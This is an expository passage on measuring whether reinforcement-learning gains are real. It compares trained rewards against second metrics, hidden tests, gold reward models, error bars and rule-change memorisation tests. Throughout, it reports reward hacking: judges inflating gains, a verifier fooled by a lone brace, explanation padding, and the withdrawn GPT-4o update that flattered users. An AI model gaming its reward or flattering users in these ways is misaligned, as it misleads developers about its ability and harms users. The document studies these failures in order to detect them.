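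The table shows how pass rates changed over 75 training steps, in percentage points. The policies started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the figures are averages over three groups of tasks. The unconfirmed gain is the rise measured by the reward minus the rise measured by the rules.

| Reward during training | Rise according to the reward | Rise according to the rules | Unconfirmed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
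| OSWorld rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge showed by far the largest improvement, but only a sixth of it also appeared under the rules. Its pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the rules' at the start of training and 17.7 points higher by the end, so a comparison before training would have made it look strict. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges, but it also showed the smallest improvement. The share of the improvement that did not appear under the rules was 37% for OS-Themis and 31% for SeekJudge.

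The zero for the OSWorld rules holds by construction, so it doesn't measure their quality. The policies trained on the rules did best on the training tasks, with an average success rate of 56.2% against 48.9% for those trained on SeekJudge. On separate test tasks, scored by the same rules, their success rate was 30.2% against 31.6%. That difference is small, but across both base models in the study, SeekJudge led by 3.3 points on the test tasks, about 2.9 times the standard error, even though the other policies had trained on the scoring rules.

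An unconfirmed gain may also be real, because rules reject some successful attempts. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts at web tasks with human labels, rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that people considered successful. In another collection, a rule and an AI judge disagreed on 71 attempts, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48 of them. These figures involve other tasks and a different judge, so they can't be used to correct the 4.2-point figure for SeekJudge, but they are a reason not to treat all of it as reward hacking.

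SeekJudge also falls short of the fourth requirement. It scores an attempt on several scales, and a small model then combines the scores into a reward. The researchers fitted this model on about 1,000 attempts labelled by the OSWorld rules. The rules therefore helped shape the reward that they were later used to check, which may have made the two agree more. In one setting, the researchers replaced the small model with one fitted without any attempts by the policy. Success on test tasks fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% for the policy trained on the rules. The replacement was fitted partly on labels produced by another benchmark's rules, so it reduces the dependence on rules but does not remove it.

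### Independent judges and hidden tests

When a task has no reliable automatic check, developers may bring in new judges after training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model to turn users' questions into better search queries. One reward depended mainly on how high the search ranked passages that contained the answer. Another combined this with a rubric based on experts' grades for about 100 queries. A language model applied the rubric during training.

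With the combined reward, the search put an answer among the first three passages for up to 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% for the original questions. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the reward favoured answers in the first three places. The researchers therefore had another model write an answer from the passages that each search returned. Two judges not used in training graded these answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric.

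Both judges gave higher average grades to every version trained with the rubric than to the version trained on search results alone. When the answer drew on three passages, the average rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is only about a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it supports the claim that the rubric reward worked better than the search reward, but not that training improved the answers.

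The researchers took the disagreement between the two judges as a sign that the judges scored independently. The standard deviation between their two grades for an answer averaged about 0.12. But one judge gave much higher grades, averaging 0.85 against the other's 0.64. If its grade had been exactly 0.21 higher on every answer, the standard deviation would already be about 0.11. Most of the disagreement may therefore come from one judge grading more strictly, and the two could still rank the answers similarly. Choosing judges from different model families makes shared errors less likely, but checking their grades against human-labelled answers would test for such errors directly.

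The study also illustrates why a second metric needs room to improve. Without any rewriting, the first ten passages already included an answer for 83.3% of questions. The best trained model raised this to only 83.9%, a much smaller gain than for the first three passages. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the metric being near its ceiling. The remaining 16% could include many questions that a better query would not help with.

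A developer can also keep a second metric out of the optimisation by hiding it until the work is finished. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 papers on AI into tasks in which AI agents try to beat each paper's method. An agent may test its own method on a visible evaluation as often as the computing budget allows. The hidden evaluation enters its workspace only after the agent has finished and the system has locked the method. The agent's weights don't change during such a run, but repeated testing optimises for the visible score much as training does.

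On ten of the cheaper tasks, visible and hidden scores mostly agreed. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the runs in the same order, was 0.57 when agents started from the paper's method and 0.69 when they had to invent their own. In 8% and 5% of runs respectively, the agent's method beat the paper's on the visible score but did worse on the hidden one. The hidden evaluation uses a separate part of the same task, so it is better at detecting methods that overfit the visible data than at finding flaws in how the task measures progress. The hidden score alone would be a cleaner measure than the project's leaderboard, which averages the two scores and so still includes the one that agents optimised.

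Lu and colleagues later used the hidden scores as part of the reward for training a small model to propose research ideas, so the scores were no longer a second metric for that model. The researchers therefore tested its ideas on ten papers left out of the training data, with a stronger model carrying out each idea. The median score rose from 41 before training to 106 afterwards, on a scale where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of a leading model's result. This is evidence that the training carried over to new papers, although the researchers tested only one idea per paper at each stage.

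## Estimating the real gain from two scores

When a model's score on the rule it was trained with goes up, its score on the second metric can go up, stay flat or go down. Each outcome has several possible explanations.

| Second metric | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Rises | The goal improved; both scores reward the same mistake; something other than the ability changed, such as how well the model follows the test's format; chance |
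| Stays flat | The policy learned only the rule; the goal improved, but the metric is too coarse, too close to its ceiling or based on too few items to register it; gains on some items cancelled losses on others |
| Falls | Training damaged the goal; the policy now answers in a form that the second metric misreads; chance |

Several encouraging scores can still mislead. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model approved of almost anything users told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and the people who tried both versions preferred the new one. Expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery.

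### Selecting on one score

How much of a gain is real depends on how the errors in the two scores are related. In a simple model, each response to a prompt has a true quality *T*. The rule used in training scores it as *R* = *T* + *E*, and the second metric scores it as *M* = *T* + *F*. The errors *E* and *F* are independent of *T* but may be related to each other. All these quantities are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve.

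Suppose training does nothing except favour responses with a high *R*. With jointly normal quantities, selecting on one raises the average of another in a straight line. The slope is their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, divided by the variance of the quantity used for selection. Because *E* is independent of *T*, the covariance of *T* and *R* is simply Var(*T*), so

$$\text{gain in } T = \text{gain in } R \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

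The covariance of *M* and *R* also includes whatever the two errors have in common:

$$\text{gain in } M = \text{gain in } R \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Cov}(E,F)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Suppose Var(*T*) and Var(*E*) are both 1, so Var(*R*) is 2, and training raises *R* by 2. The real gain is then 1, and the other 1 is error. If *E* and *F* are independent, *M* also rises by 1, which equals the real gain. If their covariance is 0.5, *M* rises by 1.5, and the developer would conclude that three quarters of the rise in *R* is real when only half is.

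The variance of *F* doesn't appear in either formula, so a crude second metric still gives the right answer on average if its errors are unrelated to the rule's, and more test items make the estimate more precise. Adding items doesn't correct a metric that shares the rule's errors. Subtracting the shared part, the gain in *R* times Cov(*E*,*F*)/Var(*R*), would correct it, but estimating that covariance requires responses whose quality people have judged.

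A developer can test part of the model without knowing *T*. The slope Cov(*M*,*R*)/Var(*R*) depends only on the two scores, so the developer can estimate it from the untrained policy's responses, as long as they compare responses to the same prompt. If the slope is 0.5 and training raises *R* by 2, *M* should rise by 1. A much smaller rise suggests that training did more than select among the kinds of response the policy already wrote. This check also works when the scores have different units, such as a pass rate and a grade from 1 to 10.

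The model stops working when training produces new kinds of response, because its variances describe the responses the policy wrote beforehand. A developer who draws a few responses and keeps the one with the highest *R* stays close to those conditions. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, draws new responses from the changed policy and rewards those in turn. After many steps it can reach responses that the original policy almost never wrote, like the single opening brace that fooled the verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Such responses are too rare to add much to Var(*E*) before training, but they can dominate the reward by the end. The second metric may also make errors on them that it never made before, so the old covariance no longer applies. (Errors with extreme values can break the formula even without such a shift.)

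If the model holds, the goal can't get worse when *R* rises, because Var(*T*)/Var(*R*) is never negative. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this argument to show that simple selection on noise could not explain the falling gold scores in their experiment.

### An experiment with an untouched reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* trained its proxies on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score was always marked as better. The paper kept a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.

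They optimised against the proxies alone, in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks its favourite, without any change to the policy's weights. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score *G*, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

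$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly that benefit wears off. Both must be fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

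The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then matched results up to *n* = 60,000. They had no such test for reinforcement learning, although they checked whether a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest.

β was smaller for larger proxies, so the decline came later and was gentler. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for every proxy size. The researchers attribute the shortfall in the early slope mainly to selection on noise, as in the simple model, and the later decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

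More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early and did not give a better gold score at any given divergence.

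The gold score came from a model, so it could be wrong too. One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold score is *T* by definition within the experiment, but it is only another *M* as a measure of what people want. The researchers say their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and human intent, and that correlation between reward models could limit how well the results carry over to real use.

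Anthropic had used a related design with real preference data. As Lambert describes it, the company split the data in half and trained a preference model with 52 billion parameters on each half. It optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors due to the particular sample of comparisons. But if the raters in both halves preferred flattering answers, both models would learn that preference, and Cov(*E*,*F*) would be positive.

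### Later experiments with better measures of the goal

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses.

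The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line, although a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. The researchers derived the square-root curve from a model of selection among normally distributed qualities, so its fit supports the normal assumption in the simple model above. In their theory, the divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They did not train any policies, so their results provide little evidence about training that produces new kinds of response.

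*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) replaced the gold model with a direct test, computing the gold reward by running the selected program. It compared selection by a learned verifier with selection by execution, and both started at a gold reward of 0.079. With the verifier, the gold reward peaked at about 512 candidates and had dropped to 0.104 by 2,048, even though the verifier's own score kept rising. With execution, it rose steadily to 0.831. The decline in *Scaling Laws* is therefore not peculiar to using one model to judge another. The result for execution is less surprising, since the selection rule was also the measure of success.

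Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used small programs that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features account for each decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters explained the programs' decisions, and its true score depended on whether it cited the right features. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with either the true score or a flawed version of it. Before this training, its true score was 0.731.

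| Reward during training | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Did it cite the features that matter, with no penalty for extras? | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.515 | 0.678 |
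| Exact score computed with one access rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Features read by a language model | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The final rewards come from training and the true scores from 96 separate examples, so even the exact score differs between the columns. Still, the final reward is a poor measure of how good the final model is. The run with the missing rule produced a far better model, despite a much lower final reward, than the run that checked only whether the cited features were enough. In that second run, the model learned to pad its explanations, and late in training it cited eight features in a case where three were enough.

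When training rewarded only the right decision, by contrast, almost every response earned full marks from the start, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score stayed flat within the margin of error. The missing rule did little harm because it mostly didn't change how responses ranked, and the ranking largely determines which responses training reinforces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every proxy score is wrong, but the highest-scoring response is still the best one. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that best-of-*n* and similar methods can produce several curves, including steady improvement and immediate decline. A peak followed by a fall is therefore common but not inevitable.

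Arunkumar and colleagues also repeated the comparison with different software, two model families and several other changes. In all ten repetitions, the model trained to cite enough features did worse than one trained on the exact score, by between 0.017 and 0.096, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The difference in the original runs was 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for why it was so much larger. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

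The same pattern appears when a rubric supplies the reward. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the trained score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the trained score climbed to 72%. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints could miss when further training began to do harm.

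### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A second metric can also rise or fall by chance, depending on which questions are in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for right-or-wrong answers. The table applies it to scores near 50%. The last column shows how large a difference between two models must be for chance alone to produce it less than 5% of the time, if each model answers a separate set of questions.

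| Test items | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | 20 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 8 points |

Developers can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the results one by one. Suppose a model gets 150 of 300 items right before training and 165 afterwards, a gain of five points. If *u* items changed from wrong to right and *v* from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

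$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

With 25 improvements and 10 losses, the standard error is 2.0 points instead of 4.1. If training had made no difference, the 35 changed items would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.7% of the time. With 60 improvements and 45 losses, the gain would still be five points, but the standard error would be 3.4 points and the gain could easily be due to chance. A report should therefore state how many items changed in each direction.

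On 50 items, even a ten-point gain may not be convincing. If seven items improved and two got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. But a large fall can be unmistakable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a legal reasoning model before and after training on 320 held-out examples. The model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4, while its training reward climbed. It also wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Chance can't explain a split of 141 to 4, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell why the answers became wrong.

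The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguished from noise if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

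Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance of a model's score only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Averaging four answers per question instead of using one halves the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers less random, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

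A smooth training curve can give false confidence. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve doesn't show how much the result would change with different ones. Wang finds that when models are compared on the same questions, variation in each model's answers is usually a larger problem than the choice of questions, but a developer has to check this for each test.

Treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. In one of Miller's examples, treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62.

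*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the usual normal approximation tend to be too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 50 questions right on a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from about 93% to 100% in that case.

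Such errors have affected claims about reinforcement learning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models repeatedly on mathematics competitions with 30 or 40 problems. Changing only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, moved scores by 5 to 15 points. For several models with 1.5 billion parameters, the improvement reported on AIME 2024 was within the range of scores the starting model reached by chance. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs of such a test. DeepSeek reported a gain of more than 60 points on the same competition for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. That gain is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

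A developer can conclude from a flat second metric that the ability stayed the same only if the confidence interval for the change is narrow enough to exclude any gain that matters. If the metric rises by one point with a standard error of two, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about five, which is too wide a range to support that conclusion.

### Why one training run is not enough

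Testing one trained model on more questions gives a better estimate of that model's ability, but doesn't show whether the same training would work again. Each run samples different responses and often gets the problems in a different order, so the same recipe can produce different models. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, two runs with the exact reward reached true scores of 0.838 and 0.905. The standard error of each was under 0.02, so the choice of test examples is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

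The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation σ between runs of the same recipe and on the smallest difference Δ the developer wants to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each recipe needs about

$$\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for the variation its authors measured. A five-point gain requires 16 runs per recipe and a two-point gain about 99, which implies a standard deviation of about five points. The formula needs the spread between separate training runs. The fluctuation of one run from step to step, or the sampling error of one test, can't replace it.

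Some training is more predictable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three runs of reinforcement learning on programming tasks had a standard deviation of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of one point, four runs per recipe would be enough to detect a two-point gain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also used three runs and estimated a margin of 0.02 for the final performance that its fitted curves predict. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but these results suggest that large, stable training setups may need far fewer than 99 runs.

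The spread can also differ between measures of the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. The language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A strict checker would mark all of those responses wrong, so its score could change a lot without any change in ability. Developers should therefore measure the spread separately for the trained rule and the second metric. To see how much of the gain carries over, they can calculate both gains for each run and compare the runs.

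For the largest models, even a second run may cost too much. A developer with a single run can still use a paired comparison with the model before training to show that this particular model improved on the second metric. But that comparison can't show that the reward or the training method would reliably produce the same improvement for someone else.

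## Changing the rule to test for memorisation

A second metric may stay flat because the policy learned only the trained rule, or for other reasons. A developer can test the first explanation directly by training the policy under one rule, stating a different rule in the test prompt, and scoring the responses by the new rule.

The two rules must require different answers to the same problem, or a policy that gives its old answers will still pass. The new rule also shouldn't make the problems harder, because a lower score could then be due to the added difficulty rather than memorisation.

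### One hand under two rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this procedure with the make-24 card game that Lambert describes. The player must make 24 using each of the four cards once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the values.

Take a hand with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. The ace counts as 1, so the solutions are:

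- King counts as 10: 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24
- King counts as 13: (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

A policy that has memorised the training rule will give the first formula again at test time. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the hand now contains a 13 instead of a 10, and with that change the formula gives 33. A policy can also read the new rule correctly and still fail. In a sample exchange from the paper, the response counts the king as 13 but then offers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34.

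The game's reward deducts two points for using a number that isn't in the hand and one point for a wrong total, but the success rate counts both as failures. A hand without face cards has the same solutions under both rules, so Chu and colleagues required at least one face card in every test hand.

### Results on unseen rules

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on example answers so that it would respond in the right format. They then trained the resulting model with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

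The other task was street navigation. During training, the model chose compass directions such as "northeast", but the test prompt offered only relative directions such as "slightly left". The table shows the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct single steps in navigation, both under the unseen rules.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
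|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. But even after reinforcement learning, the model failed on about 85% of the hands. The navigation figures also measure accuracy on single steps, which is higher than accuracy on whole routes would be. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete about 42% of ten-step routes, and the starting model would complete about 12%. With images, neither kind of training produced a model that completed more than 1% of routes.

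The card results also depend on feedback. The model had up to five attempts at each hand, with a message from a verifier after each failure, and needed only one success. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning raised the new-rule score by 0.48 points with one verification step and by 5.99 points with ten. The fine-tuned models had learned from correct single answers and had no practice in using feedback. This lack of practice can't fully explain why their new-rule scores fell, because the score also fell when the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that included mistakes and the verifier's messages.

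Two features of the card test make a low score harder to interpret. Training never involved card values above 10, so the new rule changes the arithmetic as well as the meaning of the cards. Also, the task description in the sample prompt for the new rule gives face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but the answer template still has a line that counts them as 10. If the prompts in the experiment contained the same line, a model that used 10 may have been following the prompt.

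Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to produce "near-exact copies of training examples", but their test also detects general habits. For example, a policy that counts every king as 10 can do so in hands it has never seen, where it has no example to copy. In one such failure they print, the prompt allowed only relative directions, but an overtrained model answered "northwest", which would have been correct under the compass rule.

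### Scoring by the old rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what fine-tuned models do when they fail such a test. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Renaming the moves doesn't change how hard the puzzles are. For the card game, they added rules under which all face cards count as 5 or all count as 7, so the values stay within the range used in training.

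Fine-tuning models on answers alone usually raised success under the new rules briefly, before it collapsed. To find out why, the researchers measured *validity*, the share of responses that comply with the new rule, whether or not they solve the problem. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses the move names in the prompt. A card response is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and contains a legal formula. Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly, so the models could follow new instructions before fine-tuning made them stop.

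Validity can be low because a model is following the old rule or because it is writing gibberish, so the researchers built a *fake environment* to distinguish the two. Its prompt states the new rule, but the program scores responses by the old one. To succeed in the fake version of Sokoban, a model has to solve the puzzle with move names that the prompt has replaced, which it is very unlikely to do out of confusion or lack of skill. A high score is therefore evidence that the model has memorised the trained rule and can still play well by it.

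The table shows success rates in Sokoban for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "New rule" means numbered moves, and "old rule" means the fake environment.

| Training | Qwen, trained rule | Qwen, new rule | Qwen, old rule | Llama, trained rule | Llama, new rule | Llama, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 0% | 91% | 91% | 0% |
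| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% | 99% | 43% | 32% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 0% | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 0% | 43% | 28% | 0% |

The models trained on answers alone solved no puzzles under the new rule but at least 90% under the old one. They could still play Sokoban but ignored the new names. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a frozen prompt. The definitions of the moves were the same in every training example, so the models could do well without reading them.

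To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the move names in each training example with four random words and defined each word, so a model had to read the definitions to succeed. Both models' success under the new rule rose from zero to about 90%, and their scores under the old rule fell to zero. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers, without varying the prompts, helped less. With this training, Llama solved 43% of puzzles by the new rule and 32% by the old one, so it appears to have followed each rule part of the time.

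The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret. Those models were first fine-tuned for ten steps on worked reasoning, so they differ from the answers-only models in more than the training method. Llama also scored only 43% on the rule it was trained on, so its 28% under the new rule is about two thirds of its score under the familiar one.

In the card game, Lin and colleagues could separate a change of rule from a change in difficulty. These are Llama's results:

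| Training | Trained rule | New rule: face cards count as 5 | New rule: 11, 12 and 13 | Old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

With varied prompts, the model solved 64% of hands when face cards counted as 5, but only 6% under the rule that Chu and colleagues used. It had stopped using the old rule, so the larger numbers in the new rule are the more likely cause of the remaining failures. Someone who saw only the 6% could easily have attributed it to memorisation. Worked reasoning raised the score from 6% to 86%, which suggests that the model needed practice working through the arithmetic.

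For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average test score, excluding the fake environment. They therefore chose the models partly by their new-rule scores, which may be slightly too high as a result. This selection can't explain a rise from 0% to 89%, but it makes small differences between the better methods less reliable.

Training on varied prompts also changes what the test measures. A model that has trained with hundreds of invented move names has practised reading definitions, so testing it with new names is closer to testing it on a held-out prompt than on a held-out rule. To test such a model for memorisation, a developer would have to change something that stayed fixed throughout training.

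### Reading the two scores together

A low new-rule score can mean that the policy ignored the new rule or that it followed the rule and failed. Let *f* be the share of responses that follow the new rule and *o* the share that follow the old one. Let *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> be the shares of those responses that solve the problem. If no response can satisfy both rules, the scores are

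$$N = f\,p_{\text{new}}, \qquad O = o\,p_{\text{old}}$$

where *N* is the score by the new rule and *O* the score by the old one.

The old-rule score, *O*, can distinguish between two policies that both score 20% by the new rule. Suppose the first follows the new rule in a fifth of its responses and the old rule in the rest, and always solves the problem by whichever rule it follows. Its *O* is 80%, and it needs to learn to follow the rule in the prompt. The second always follows the new rule but solves only a fifth of the problems. Its *O* is zero, and it needs to get better at solving problems under the new rule.

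| Score by the new rule | Score by the old rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The policy follows the stated rule and can solve the problems under it |
| Low | High | The policy has memorised the trained rule and can still solve the problems under it |
| Low | Low | The policy has lost the ability or never had it, the new problems are harder, or it misunderstood the prompt or gave an unreadable answer |
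| High | High | The test doesn't separate the rules |

If the policy gets only one attempt and no response satisfies both rules, *N* and *O* can't add up to more than 100%. When both are high, many problems probably have answers that pass under both rules. Repeated attempts can also make both high, since a policy could try counting the king as 10 and then as 13.

Low scores under both the new and old rules need further evidence to interpret. Qwen, trained on answers alone in the card game, solved 61% of hands under the trained rule. When face cards counted as 5, it solved 23% by the new rule and only 1% in the fake environment, which scores by the old rule. It had not simply kept the old rule, but it had not fully adapted to the new one either. In another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty kept Llama close to the original model during fine-tuning. It scored 5% by the new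 rule and 0% by the old one, but it also solved only 10% of hands under the trained rule, so it had barely learned the game.

Validity helps here because it estimates *f*. If 25% of responses are valid and 20% are correct, the policy solves about 80% of the problems on which it follows the new rule. But those may be the easier problems, so the 80% may not hold for the rest. Validity can also overestimate *f*. In Sokoban, the answer "2" counts as valid even if the model wrongly takes it to mean "up".

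Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made a similar distinction between noticing a condition and applying it. They altered competition problems and well-known puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. A language model then read the start of each response to judge whether the tested model had noticed the altered condition. The researchers calculated accuracy only for the responses where it had.

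On 34 altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised the condition in 82% of responses, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Among responses that recognised the condition, QwQ-32B's were less accurate, at 49% against 59%. This suggests that the reasoning model noticed the condition but was worse at acting on it. The evidence is weak because the margins of error, about seven or eight points on each accuracy figure, overlap. On 50 altered MATH problems, the accuracy gap was similar, at 48% against 56%.

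A high old-rule score doesn't show where the policy learned the old rule. Face cards also count as 10 in blackjack, so a model may have learned that before it was trained on this game. Chen and colleagues give a clearer example from their problems with rules that contradict ordinary mathematics. One prompt redefined how to count a number's divisors, so that 12 had five. The trained model answered six, which is correct under the usual definition, and it almost certainly learned that definition in its original training on text. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake in 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models often gave the stock solution even though it no longer fitted. Models may well have seen such puzzles before, and contaminated benchmarks have the same problem.

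The developer should also calculate both scores before training. If the old-rule score was already high, the training being evaluated did not create the habit. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, validity was high at first and fell during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably caused the drop.

### When training preserves the ability to follow a new rule

The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* became a common summary of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By October 2026, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) had concluded that fine-tuned models may generalise poorly because of how people train them rather than an inherent limit. Much of the newer evidence comes from tests in other subjects, so it is more informative about transfer in general than about changed rules.

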